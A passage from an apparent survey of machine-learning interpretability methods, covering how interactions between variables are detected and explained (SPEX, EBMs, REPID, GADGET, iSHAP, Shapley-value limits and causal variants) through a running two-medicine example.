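Twenty thousand runs still take a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold with a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words has a large effect, some of its smaller subgroups do too. It trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model's output on masked inputs, then calculates the effects from the trees. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they grow one split at a time, so a tree is likely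 to find an interaction between two words if one of them already makes a difference by itself. Running time fell by less than the number of runs, about threefold on film reviews and fivefold on captioned images.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on data that included texts of up to 512 words. On average, it predicted the output about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one number per input. They also used it to study interactions between attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. In Llama-3.1-8B, interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers than in early ones.

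ProxySPEX did worse in simulations where interactions were sparse but not hierarchical. A simple example is the model of five yes-or-no variables whose output depends only on whether the number of yeses is even. It is very sparse, with a single interaction among all five variables. But no smaller group of variables has any effect, so no first split improves a tree's predictions.

### Tensor methods

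Other researchers look for regular structure in the table of values instead of assuming that most effects are zero. A tensor is a table with many dimensions, and a tensor network stores a large tensor as a set of small linked tables. Kim and Lee apply tensor networks to the formula for Faith-Shap, where many coefficients depend only on the sizes of the groups. This gives exact results much faster. With 20 variables and interactions up to order three, their method took about eight seconds, while an existing program ran out of memory at 16 variables.

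However, the method still needs v for every group. In Kim and Lee's tests, each v was an average over 100 background cases, so 20 variables would need more than 100 million predictions before the fast calculation could begin. They put the practical limit at about 25 variables. They also describe a related method from 2025, Interaction Tensor SHAP, which speeds up the Shapley-Taylor index.

Heidari and colleagues speed up ordinary Shapley values with a substitute model that is also a tensor network and avoids the full table. The guarantee is weaker for interactions, because the possible error doubles with each variable added to the interaction. On a diabetes dataset, they compared their results with exact ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in proportions and 0 for no relation. The similarity was 0.99 for single variables, 0.64 for pairs and only 0.14 for triples.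 A sampling method with 1,000 runs of the model did no better on pairs and only slightly better on triples, at 0.18, so both methods were nearly useless for three-way interactions on these data.

The results were better when the researchers could build the right structure into the network. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules with a tensor network that has the same shape as the molecule, so distant atoms can interact only through the atoms between them. On a set of small molecules, the cosine similarity was 0.99 for single atoms and 0.97 for pairs. Training the network takes time, though. In one comparison on 20 molecules, a single explanation took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for an exact method designed for this type of model. The tensor network was faster for 17 of the 20 molecules when each was explained 50 times.

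### Is the sparsity in the model or in the method?

SPEX can only return a sparse description, so its sparse results are not evidence that the model itself is sparse. Kang and colleagues report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the possible effects in their results are non-zero. But a text of 340 words has more than 10¹⁰² groups of words, so any list of a few hundred effects would give a similarly tiny percentage. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the model is not sparse.

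The predictions for new masks are much better evidence. If the model's output depended on millions of effects of similar size, a short list of them could not predict it. Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 effects to match the accuracy of their full set of trees. So sparsity does seem to be partly a property of these language models, at least in their response to random masking.

The evidence for hierarchy is weaker. Butler and colleagues listed the largest effects for 20 samples from two tasks. For each effect, they checked what share of the groups formed by removing one input were also on the list. The average was over 80%. But they took the effects from SPEX, which assumes sparsity, and the measure is lenient because the constant and most single-variable effects automatically score 100%. The example of the two medicines would score 83%, even though Y interacts with X without having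 a main effect.

Random masking also makes some interactions very hard to detect. It removes half of the words on average, so the tests provide little information about nearly complete texts. Suppose a model's answer changes only when 20 particular words are all present. About one random mask in a million keeps all 20, so a list of interactions that omitted this one would still predict the output for almost every mask. But it would be wrong about the original text, which is the text being explained.

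Sparsity also varies between types of model. Bordt and von Luxburg calculated the effect of every group of variables, without assuming that most were zero, and found that a random forest trained on income data relied on very high-order interactions. Their datasets had few variables, and sampling error may have added some spurious effects, but the result is a reason not to assume sparsity. A user of SPEX or ProxySPEX can check the assumption by testing the method's predictions on new masks, including some that remove only a few words.

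## Can interactions be confined so that simple explanations hold?

A complete list of a model's interactions is little help if nobody can understand it. Some researchers therefore try to keep interactions out of most of the explanation. They allow only a few when they build the model, divide the cases into regions where a variable has nearly the same effect in every case, or explain a group of interacting variables as a whole.

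### Additive models with a few pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, started from the generalized additive model, which has one curve for each variable and no interactions. People can read such models, but they are significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. The researchers added terms for a small number of pairs and called the result a GA2M:

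g(average outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the selected pairs. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where the effects add, such as log-odds for a probability. A reader can see the whole model as a set of curves and heatmaps.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast version of this model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the software, each training step uses a single variable and corrects only a tiny part of the remaining error. Training cycles repeatedly through the variables, so their order does not matter.

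Choosing the pairs is harder, because 50 variables already form 1,225 of them. EBMs use a quick filter called FAST, which *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes:

1. Fit the main effects and calculate the error that remains for each case.
2. For every pair, cut the range of each variable in two. This makes four quadrants. Predict the remaining error with one constant per quadrant.
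3. Rank the pairs by how much this reduces the error, and keep the best few.
4. Fit more detailed trees to the remaining error for those pairs.

In the example of the two medicines, the main effects leave errors of −5, +5, +5 and −5, which the four quadrants capture exactly. But FAST can't detect an interaction that appears only when three or more variables are considered together. For example, if a model's output depends on whether the number of yeses among five yes-or-no variables is even, no pair of variables reduces the error, and the best GA2M predicts the average for everyone.

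### Moving main effects out of the pairs

A pair term can contain effects that belong to a single variable, which makes the curves misleading. For example, in the regression formula for the two medicines, the curve for Y rises by 10 points, but the pair term takes 20 points away from patients on both medicines. Lengerich and colleagues correct such models with an algorithm they call purification. For each row and column of the pair term, it subtracts the average and adds it to the curve for the corresponding variable.

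| Step | Constant | X: off, on | Y: off, on | Pair: neither, X alone, Y alone, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 50 | 0, 20 | 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, −20 |
| Move the averages for each value of X | 50 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, +10, 0, −10 |
| Move the averages for each value of Y | 50 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | −5, +5, +5, −5 |
| Move the average of each curve to the constant | 60 | −5, +5 | 0, 0 | −5, +5, +5, −5 |

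The predictions are the same in every row, and the last row is the functional ANOVA decomposition. When variables are correlated, correcting the averages for one can disturb those for the other, so the algorithm repeats the steps until all the averages are zero. In models with interactions among more variables, it moves effects from the largest groups of variables down to the smaller ones.

Purification makes the curves comparable between models, but a reader still has to look at the heatmaps, because the curve for Y is now flat.

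### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. One reason was that a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

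The pattern was real. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk abstract, explains that patients with asthma received faster and more aggressive treatment, which reduced their risk. The plan was to treat low-risk patients outside hospital, so a model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could have deprived them of the treatment that protected them.

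*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) presents an EBM for pneumonia that learned the same pattern. It also predicted lower risk for people with a history of heart disease or chest pain. Caruana considers the model suitable for health insurers, who need to predict what happens under current treatment, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. One of his corrections stops the predicted risk from falling with age among people over 100.

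A partial dependence plot could probably have revealed the asthma pattern in a neural network too, but an additive model is easier to repair because asthma's effect is confined to one curve and a known set of heatmaps. Somebody still has to notice the problem first. If the model also includes asthma medication, that variable could produce the same pattern after the asthma curve has been corrected.

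### What the restriction costs

For data in tables, limiting a model to interactions between pairs of variables often reduces accuracy very little. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models. With one set of variables, the EBM scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.8439, and the best model, TabICL, scored 0.8440. TabICL is a foundation model, trained in advance to work with many different tables. It took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

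Equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same person. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models, but at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. EBMs had the highest average, at 0.9188, followed by two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168. Two models proposed in the paper, which are more compact, averaged 0.9105 and 0.9048, so the added simplicity reduced accuracy somewhat. The EBMs' lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM averaged 0.909, and EBMs and XGBoost averaged about 0.908.

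### Dividing the cases into regions

People who can't change the model can divide the cases instead. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, look for regions in which one variable affects every case in nearly the same way. Their method starts from the individual lines behind a partial dependence plot:

1. Subtract each line's own average, so that only its shape matters.
2. Measure how far the lines are from their average curve, as a sum of squared distances.
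3. Try every possible split on every other variable, and choose the one that most reduces this sum within the two resulting groups.
4. Split the groups again in the same way until further splits bring too little improvement.

For medicine Y, each patient's line runs from −5 to +5 if they do not take X, and from +5 to −5 if they do. The average line is flat, and each patient adds 50 to the sum of squared distances from it. After a split on X, the lines within each group are identical, so the sum is zero. The effect of Y can then be stated exactly for each group, as it adds 10 points for patients who do not take X and subtracts 10 for those who do.

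The share of the sum that each split removes also measures the interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this measure does not depend on the main effects, unlike the H-statistic. They tested it on a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases, in which the slope of one variable was −8, 0, +8 or +16, depending on two others. The first split removed 83.5% of the differences between lines, and splitting both resulting groups again brought the total to 97.5%.

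This simulation also shows a disadvantage of dividing the cases. The two other variables changed the slope independently, one by 8 and the other by 16, so a GA2M would need only two pair terms, whereas dividing the cases took four regions. With ten such yes-or-no variables, a GA2M would need ten pair terms, but an exact division would need up to 1,024 regions.

In data on 891 Titanic passengers, the average curve for age fell until about 20 and then flattened. REPID split the passengers by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply between infancy and their twenties. Women in the upper and middle classes had a high chance at every age. The splits removed 64% of the differences between lines, leaving more than a third inside the regions.

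### One set of regions for several variables

REPID finds separate regions for each variable, so a reader has to learn a new division for each one. To explain medicine X, for example, it would split on Y. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which adds up the differences for several variables and looks for one set of regions that reduces the total. GADGET also works with accumulated local effects and Shapley values. If the splits can use every interacting variable, it eventually reaches regions without interactions, where the effects add.

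Reaching such regions may take a very large number of splits. Suppose a model multiplies two independent variables that are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. To explain one of them, we can divide the other into k equal intervals, which leaves 1/k² of the differences between lines. Two intervals remove 75% of the differences and four remove about 94%, but no number of intervals removes them all. Choosing one split at a time can also fail. If the effect of Y is +10 when two yes-or-no variables match and −10 when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either variable alone doesn't reduce the differences, so the search may stop before it tries both.

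The results on real data vary. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, one split between working days and other days removed 88% of the differences. Working days had peaks at rush hour, and other days had the opposite pattern. For spam emails, Herbinger and colleagues first reduced 57 variables to the 12 with clear interactions. Dividing the data into five regions then removed 67% of the differences. The explanation still requires 60 curves, one for each variable in each region, which is a lot to remember, and it leaves out a third of the differences.

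Another test used the records of 3,373 defendants from Florida that Fisher and his colleagues had studied. The model predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high. On average, predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age and number of previous offences into four regions, which removed 86% of the differences. The gap was larger among people over 32 with more previous offences, and among younger people with fewer. An auditor who saw only the average could have missed these larger gaps. However, the result describes a model of the COMPAS scores and not COMPAS itself.

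When variables are correlated, a method that uses partial dependence can produce the wrong regions. In simulations with a neural network and a correlation of 0.9, GADGET with partial dependence chose the correct variable for its first split in only 70% of runs. With accumulated local effects, which avoid most impossible combinations of values, it chose correctly in every run. Both versions always chose correctly at correlations of 0.7 or less.

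Understanding a single case requires only the regions around it. The FINCH display by Kleinau and colleagues adds one condition at a time. For a winter weekend, it first shows bicycle rentals by hour for all days, then for weekends and finally for winter weekends. Each curve is a conditional average over real, similar cases, so it also includes the effects of correlated variables.

Dividing the cases is a form of segmentation, because a reader can find the right region and then read a simple curve. But the difficulty returns when someone compares regions. For example, a doctor who asks why Y helps some patients and harms others has to consider X and Y together.

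### Grouping the variables

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, keep the interactions inside groups of variables. Their method, iSHAP, explains one prediction as a sum of contributions from groups that do not overlap. It chooses the groups that minimise

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ · (number of pairs that share a group)

v(S) has the same meaning as for Shapley values, but is measured from the overall average prediction. The first part is large if the groups' separate contributions do not add up to the prediction. The second part penalizes large groups, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, iSHAP could put all the variables into a single group, which would always fit but would explain nothing.

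The number of possible groupings is enormous, so iSHAP first tests each pair for an interaction. It allows a group only if a chain of interacting pairs connects its members. An exact search compares all the remaining groupings, while a faster search starts with single variables and merges two groups at a time. iSHAP then calculates Shapley values with the groups as players.

A patient on both medicines scores only 10 points more than an untreated patient, although X alone contributes 20 points and Y alone contributes 10. Keeping the medicines separate gives a squared error of 400. Grouping them removes the error but adds a penalty of λ, so iSHAP groups them whenever λ is below 400. The explanation is then that the medicines together add 10 points, including an interaction of −20.

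This is chunking, and it has the same drawback. The reader can see from the interaction that the separate effects don't add, but neither number shows which medicine to stop.

Xu and colleagues tested how well explanations could predict a model's output for new cases. They made each new case by mixing the values of two existing ones, then predicted its output by adding up contributions from the explanations of those two. On credit data, iSHAP's predictions had an R² of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values reached only 0.6 to 0.7. Other researchers had designed the original test for people, but here a computer added the contributions. The results therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but they don't show whether people can use it.

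Xu and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Covid patient with diabetes and high blood pressure. SHAP gave high blood pressure a positive contribution to survival, which seems wrong for a known risk factor. An explanation using n-Shapley values contained more than 2,500 numbers and took 30 minutes to compute. iSHAP took less than a second. It grouped age with the two conditions and attributed 10.2 percentage points to their separate effects and 18.6 to their interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that these conditions reduce the chance of survival less at 55 than in the older patients who made up most of the data. This is plausible, but the figure of 18.6 doesn't show it, so a reader would need to look inside the group to check.

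The method can also miss interactions, because it checks only whether the total is right. If one pair of variables has an interaction of +5 and another has −5, the separate contributions still add up to the prediction, so iSHAP can leave both pairs ungrouped. Each variable can also belong to only one group. If age interacts with blood pressure and, separately, with heart disease, iSHAP must either group all three or leave out one interaction. Xu and colleagues plan to allow several interactions per variable.

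### A three-way interaction explained in three ways

The differences are clearest when an interaction involves more than two variables. Suppose again that the medicines interfere only in patients under seventy, so that Y subtracts 10 points for younger patients on X and adds 10 for everyone else. If all eight types of patient are equally common, the methods give these results:

| Method | Explanation | What it gives up |
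|---|---|---|
| GA2M | Y subtracts 5 for younger patients on X, and adds 5 or 15 for others | Accuracy: every predicted score is wrong by 2.5 points |
| Regions | Y adds 10 off X, adds 10 for older patients on X, and subtracts 10 for younger patients on X | Brevity: there are three regions to remember |
| Group | X, Y and age together add 10 for a younger patient on both medicines, compared with an untreated older patient | Detail: the effect of Y is not visible |

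The GA2M gets the direction of every effect right but the size wrong. The regions are exact, although two of them have the same effect and the splitting method can't join them. The group's total is also exact, but the faster search could miss it, because merging any two of the three variables does not reduce the error.

The regions are the most useful for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe Y. The GA2M would be better if many variables each changed the effect of Y a little, because the doctor could add up the changes one at a time. The group is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the medicines or the patient's other characteristics account for the score.

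### Build a readable model, or explain a complex one?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use models they can read instead of explanations of complex ones. She reasoned that an explanation must be wrong about some cases, since one that always matched the complex model could replace it, and that the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. She also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the variables have a clear meaning.

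Her first argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which imitate a complex model with a simple one. A partial dependence curve or a Shapley value can be correct about the model and still hide an interaction that a person needs to know about. Such a result may be as unhelpful to the people affected as a wrong one. Bordt and von Luxburg question how sharply the two approaches differ, because Shapley values reproduce an additive model's curves.

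Complex models are still worth explaining. An auditor has to examine the model that a company already uses. For text and images, a separate curve for each word or pixel would mean very little. Some people may also accept a less readable model if it makes fewer mistakes, for example in detecting a disease.

How often they face that choice depends on how much accuracy interactions add. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison, models with more interaction were not always more accurate. The additive models, which had no interactions, did fairly well, but on the more complex datasets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. This supports Rudin's view that complexity is often unnecessary, but not the stronger claim that it never helps. Adding terms for pairs of variables to the additive models might have closed the gap in accuracy.

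Simpler kinds of readable model can be much less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models by macro F1, a score that gives every category equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844, the paper's own readable neural network 0.878, and XGBoost 0.942. On another, the neural network scored 0.634, close to XGBoost's 0.638, while the decision tree scored 0.448. The comparison did not include EBMs, so it doesn't contradict their good results elsewhere.

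*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that EBMs performed strongly among readable models, with and without pair terms. Its model, NAMformer, was about as accurate as a comparable complex neural network and provided a readable effect for each variable, but this does not make the interactions readable.

For data in tables, Rudin's advice therefore seems right as a starting point. Anyone choosing a model can train an EBM and a complex model on the same data and compare their accuracy on new cases. If the EBM is about as accurate, there is little reason to use the complex model for a high-stakes decision. If the EBM is clearly less accurate, the complex model may be using interactions among three or more variables, which an explanation made only of curves and heatmaps would leave out.

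## What must a one-variable-at-a-time explanation leave out?

An explanation that gives each variable one fixed effect can't reproduce a model with interactions, and we can calculate how large its error is. For the two medicines, the most accurate explanation of this kind predicts 55 for patients off X and 65 for patients on X, whether or not they take Y.

| Case | Score | Additive description | Difference |
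|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| X alone | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| Y alone | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Both | 60 | 65 | −5 |

Every prediction is wrong by 5 points, so the average squared error is 25, half of the variance of 50.

No other additive description has a lower average squared error. The differences average zero among patients on X, off X, on Y and off Y, so they are uncorrelated with any sum of a contribution from X and one from Y. Any additive change to the description therefore increases the average squared error by the average square of the change. For example, adding 2 points for everyone on Y raises the error from 25 to 27.

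According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013), if the variables are independent, keeping only some terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition gives the best approximation of that form, and its error is the variance of the omitted terms. A description made only of main effects therefore loses the variance of all the interactions. Adding pairwise interactions still leaves out the variance of interactions among three or more variables. *Additive models in high dimensions* notes that for some functions of n variables, even a sum of effects that each involve up to n − 1 variables approximates the function no better than a constant does.

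When variables are correlated, the same terms may no longer be the best choice. In the example where doctors usually prescribe the medicines together and only 20% of patients take exactly one, predicting 55 and 65 is still wrong by 5 points for everyone. Predicting 52 and 62 instead reduces the average squared error from 25 to 16. The remaining error is still 39% of the variance, and the predictions for patients on exactly one medicine are now 8 points too low.

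An attribution for a single prediction avoids this error, because it only has to add up for one patient. For the patient on both medicines, +2.5 for X and −2.5 for Y cancel, leaving the average of 60, which is the correct score. The error appears when a reader uses these numbers to predict a different case, such as the same patient without Y. Removing Y's −2.5 suggests a score of 62.5, but the model gives 70. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) concludes that a local explanation that accounts for every interaction is really a global one.

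### The same attribution for opposite models

A single number per variable can be uninformative even when the variables don't interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is Shapley's efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function.

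A small example shows the problem. Suppose a health score depends on the dose of one medicine, and the four doses are equally common.

| Model | No dose | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Peaked | 30 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

Both models have an average of 50 and give 60 to a patient on the medium dose. A complete method must therefore assign the dose +10 in both. But moving to the high dose adds 10 points in the rising model and subtracts 20 in the peaked one. Adding separate contributions from other variables would not help, because a linear method would still give the dose +10.

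Suppose a doctor who sees +10 raises the dose with probability q. The doctor is then right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the peaked one, so no way of reading the attribution does better than guessing on both models. The theorem extends this result to other tasks, including finding a change that would improve someone's outcome and checking whether a model responds to a variable that should not affect its output.

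The theorem applies only when the set of possible models is rich enough to include such pairs. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model, a positive attribution for an above-average dose always means that the score rises with the dose. The theorem also doesn't cover the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the patient's current values. The gradient gives the right direction for a tiny change, though not necessarily for a large one.

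The result shows what can go wrong, not that attributions are usually no better than guessing. In the example, all complete methods agree on +10, but the doctor can't use any of them to answer the question. It is therefore misleading for Sarpong and Commey to summarise the result as showing that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable.

The doctor could run the model with the high dose, which gives 70 or 40. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of test, and they show that for a defined task, repeated runs of the model can outperform many complex attribution methods. A question about a wide range of changes takes more runs, and a few runs could miss a sharp rise or fall between the tested values.

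### Can any short explanation be complete?

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that when an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of any kind can be both short enough to understand and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision.

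Leaving out smaller terms, their inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to output y for input x. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The proof uses data compression. A program could contain the explanation, use it to compute the probabilities, and then identify y with a code that is short if y is likely. The length of that program must be at least C(y | x).

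Suppose the shortest program for a good answer takes 10,000 bits, and the AI gives that answer a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The explanation then needs about 9,000 bits, or roughly 1,300 characters of plain text. A person could read that, so the inequality rules out a readable explanation only when the gap is much larger. Nobody can calculate the gap for a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this, and treat the complexity of real environments as a plausible hypothesis.

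The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations. An explanation that is right about 99% of a model's behaviour might be very short or very long, and either would be consistent with the theorem. For the two medicines, the table of four scores is both short and complete. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who explain large models should aim to explain the parts that matter for a particular use, and that regulators should assume explanations will be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but it makes the choice of parts crucial.

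### Why methods disagree about one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which variables ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

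The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two methods that score individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

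The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data about defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the variable's value. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, even for logistic regression.

Gradients and gradients multiplied by the variables' values can rank variables differently, even in an additive model. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each year of age and 1 point for each unit of blood pressure, and a 40-year-old patient has a blood pressure of 120. The gradients are 2 and 1, so age ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the patient's value gives 80 and 120, so blood pressure ranks first. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of each variable, while the product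 measures how much each variable adds to the score compared with someone whose age and blood pressure are both zero.

Interactions cause disagreement even when methods treat absent variables in the same way. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, distinguish three ways to score a variable: when it is the only one known, when it is the last to become known, and with the Shapley average. For the patient on both medicines, with all four types of patient as background data, the results are:

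| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only variable known | +5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Last variable known | 0 | −5 |

Herbinger and colleagues prove that, if absent variables are treated the same way, such differences come only from interactions. Here, the first and last rows differ by 5 points for each medicine, and the same is true for the other three types of patient. The average squared difference is therefore 25 for each medicine, which equals the error of the best additive description. In larger models with independent variables, the average squared difference for a variable equals the variance of all the interactions that involve it.

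*GRANITE* looks for groups of cases in which the scores agree. If we consider only patients on X, all three methods give Y a score of −5 for the patient on both medicines. Correlations between variables can also make scores disagree, as with the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP.

### When disagreement is a sign of error

Two programs that calculate the same kind of Shapley value for the same model and background data should give the same result. If they don't, one of them has a bug or has used too few samples. Running each method several times on the same case helps tell sampling error from a real difference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) did this when studying how grouping ages into ranges affects SHAP and LIME attributions. LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. LIME seemed to respond little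 to the grouping, but random variation may have hidden its response.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for a case, across 20 datasets. The models' three most important variables differed in 76.8% of comparisons, but were entirely different in only 8.0%. Sampling error could not explain this, because TreeSHAP does not sample. The attributions can be correct for both models, so the disagreement is a reason not to treat either explanation as a fact about the world.

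Attribution methods can also agree with one another without being right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared three methods on a small neural network that judged the sentiment of film reviews from features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. The methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. When the researchers changed the features directly, the correlation between SHAP's scores and the size of the effects was only 0.28, and SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects.

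This comparison is imperfect because the attributions explained the small network, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". Part of the mismatch may arise because the two models use the features differently. Even for a linear classifier, where the attributions were exact, the correlation between the attributions and the size of the effects was only 0.26. So an attribution can be correct for one model and a poor guide to another that uses the same information.

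Many practitioners have no good way to decide which method to trust. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. People often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear solution, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which axioms someone prefers. But a doctor deciding whether to stop Y doesn't need to choose between axioms, because only one of the possible comparisons answers that question.

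### The model and the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed a variable in reality. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + random variation

where diabetes is 1 for people who have it and 0 for others. A big breakfast raises glucose, so it offers an innocent explanation for a high reading. Suppose the reading is 135, and 15% of patients have diabetes. With the paper's figures for the random variation, the chance of diabetes is about 91% for a patient who ate 50 units of carbohydrates, and 15% for one who ate 75.

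A good diagnostic model should therefore lower its prediction when the recorded carbohydrates increase and the glucose reading stays the same. Shapley values show this as a negative contribution from carbohydrates, but a reader could wrongly infer that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. If the patient who ate 50 units had eaten 75, the reading would have been 145, and the model would still have predicted 91%.

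This is collider bias. A collider, such as the glucose reading here, is a variable with two or more causes. Among people with the same reading, those with less of one cause tend to have more of the other, even if the causes are unrelated in the whole population.

The bias can also reverse the sign of a real association. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a model predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI), glucose and average blood sugar. People with a high BMI are more likely to have diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values give a high BMI a negative contribution. The Shapley value of BMI averages the change in predicted risk when BMI becomes known, across cases where neither, one or both of the blood measurements are already known. A high BMI raises the predicted risk when neither is known, but often lowers it when at least one is, because a high BMI helps to explain a high measurement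 even without diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's version, cc-Shapley, gives a high BMI a positive contribution. It calculates what BMI would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the blood measurements to particular values instead of observing them:

E[diabetes | BMI, do(context)] − E[diabetes | do(context)]

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. A glucose level set this way carries no information about diabetes, so there is no evidence of diabetes for BMI to explain away. In the breakfast example, the contribution of carbohydrates becomes zero.

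The original negative sign was appropriate for diagnosing diabetes, since a doctor with the blood results should take BMI into account in this way, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether a high BMI is a risk factor. The cc-Shapley method doesn't measure the effect of changing a variable either, because it sets the context but only observes the variable itself. In the breakfast example, it still gives glucose a positive contribution, although altering a glucose reading can't give anyone diabetes.

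The related do-Shapley value does measure effects, because it sets all the known variables. In the breakfast example, it would assign zero to both glucose and carbohydrates, which is correct for someone planning a treatment but useless for someone making a diagnosis.

These methods require a diagram of which variables cause which, and the data alone usually can't supply it. Martin and Haufe also assume that no common causes are missing from the diagram. For do-Shapley values, the diagram and the data together must determine the effect of setting each group of variables. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that checking this for each variable alone is enough, so ten variables need 10 checks instead of 1,023. The calculation for ten variables can still require from about ten to 1,024 different values, depending on the diagram.

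### Is a partial explanation enough for a narrow purpose?

People who defend partial explanations can accept all these limits. They can argue that nobody needs to know everything about a model, and that a number is useful if people can use it to answer one question, even if many others stay open. The example of the two medicines is a simple test of this argument.

| Question | An adequate answer | A misleading answer |
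|---|---|---|
| Would giving Y to everyone change the average score? | No: its average effect is 0 | Yes: its attribution for the patient on both is −2.5 |
| Does the model use Y? | Yes: its permutation importance is 50 | No: its average effect is 0 |
| Would the patient on both medicines score more without Y? | Yes: the model gives 70 instead of 60 | No: compared with an untreated patient, Y's attribution is 0 |

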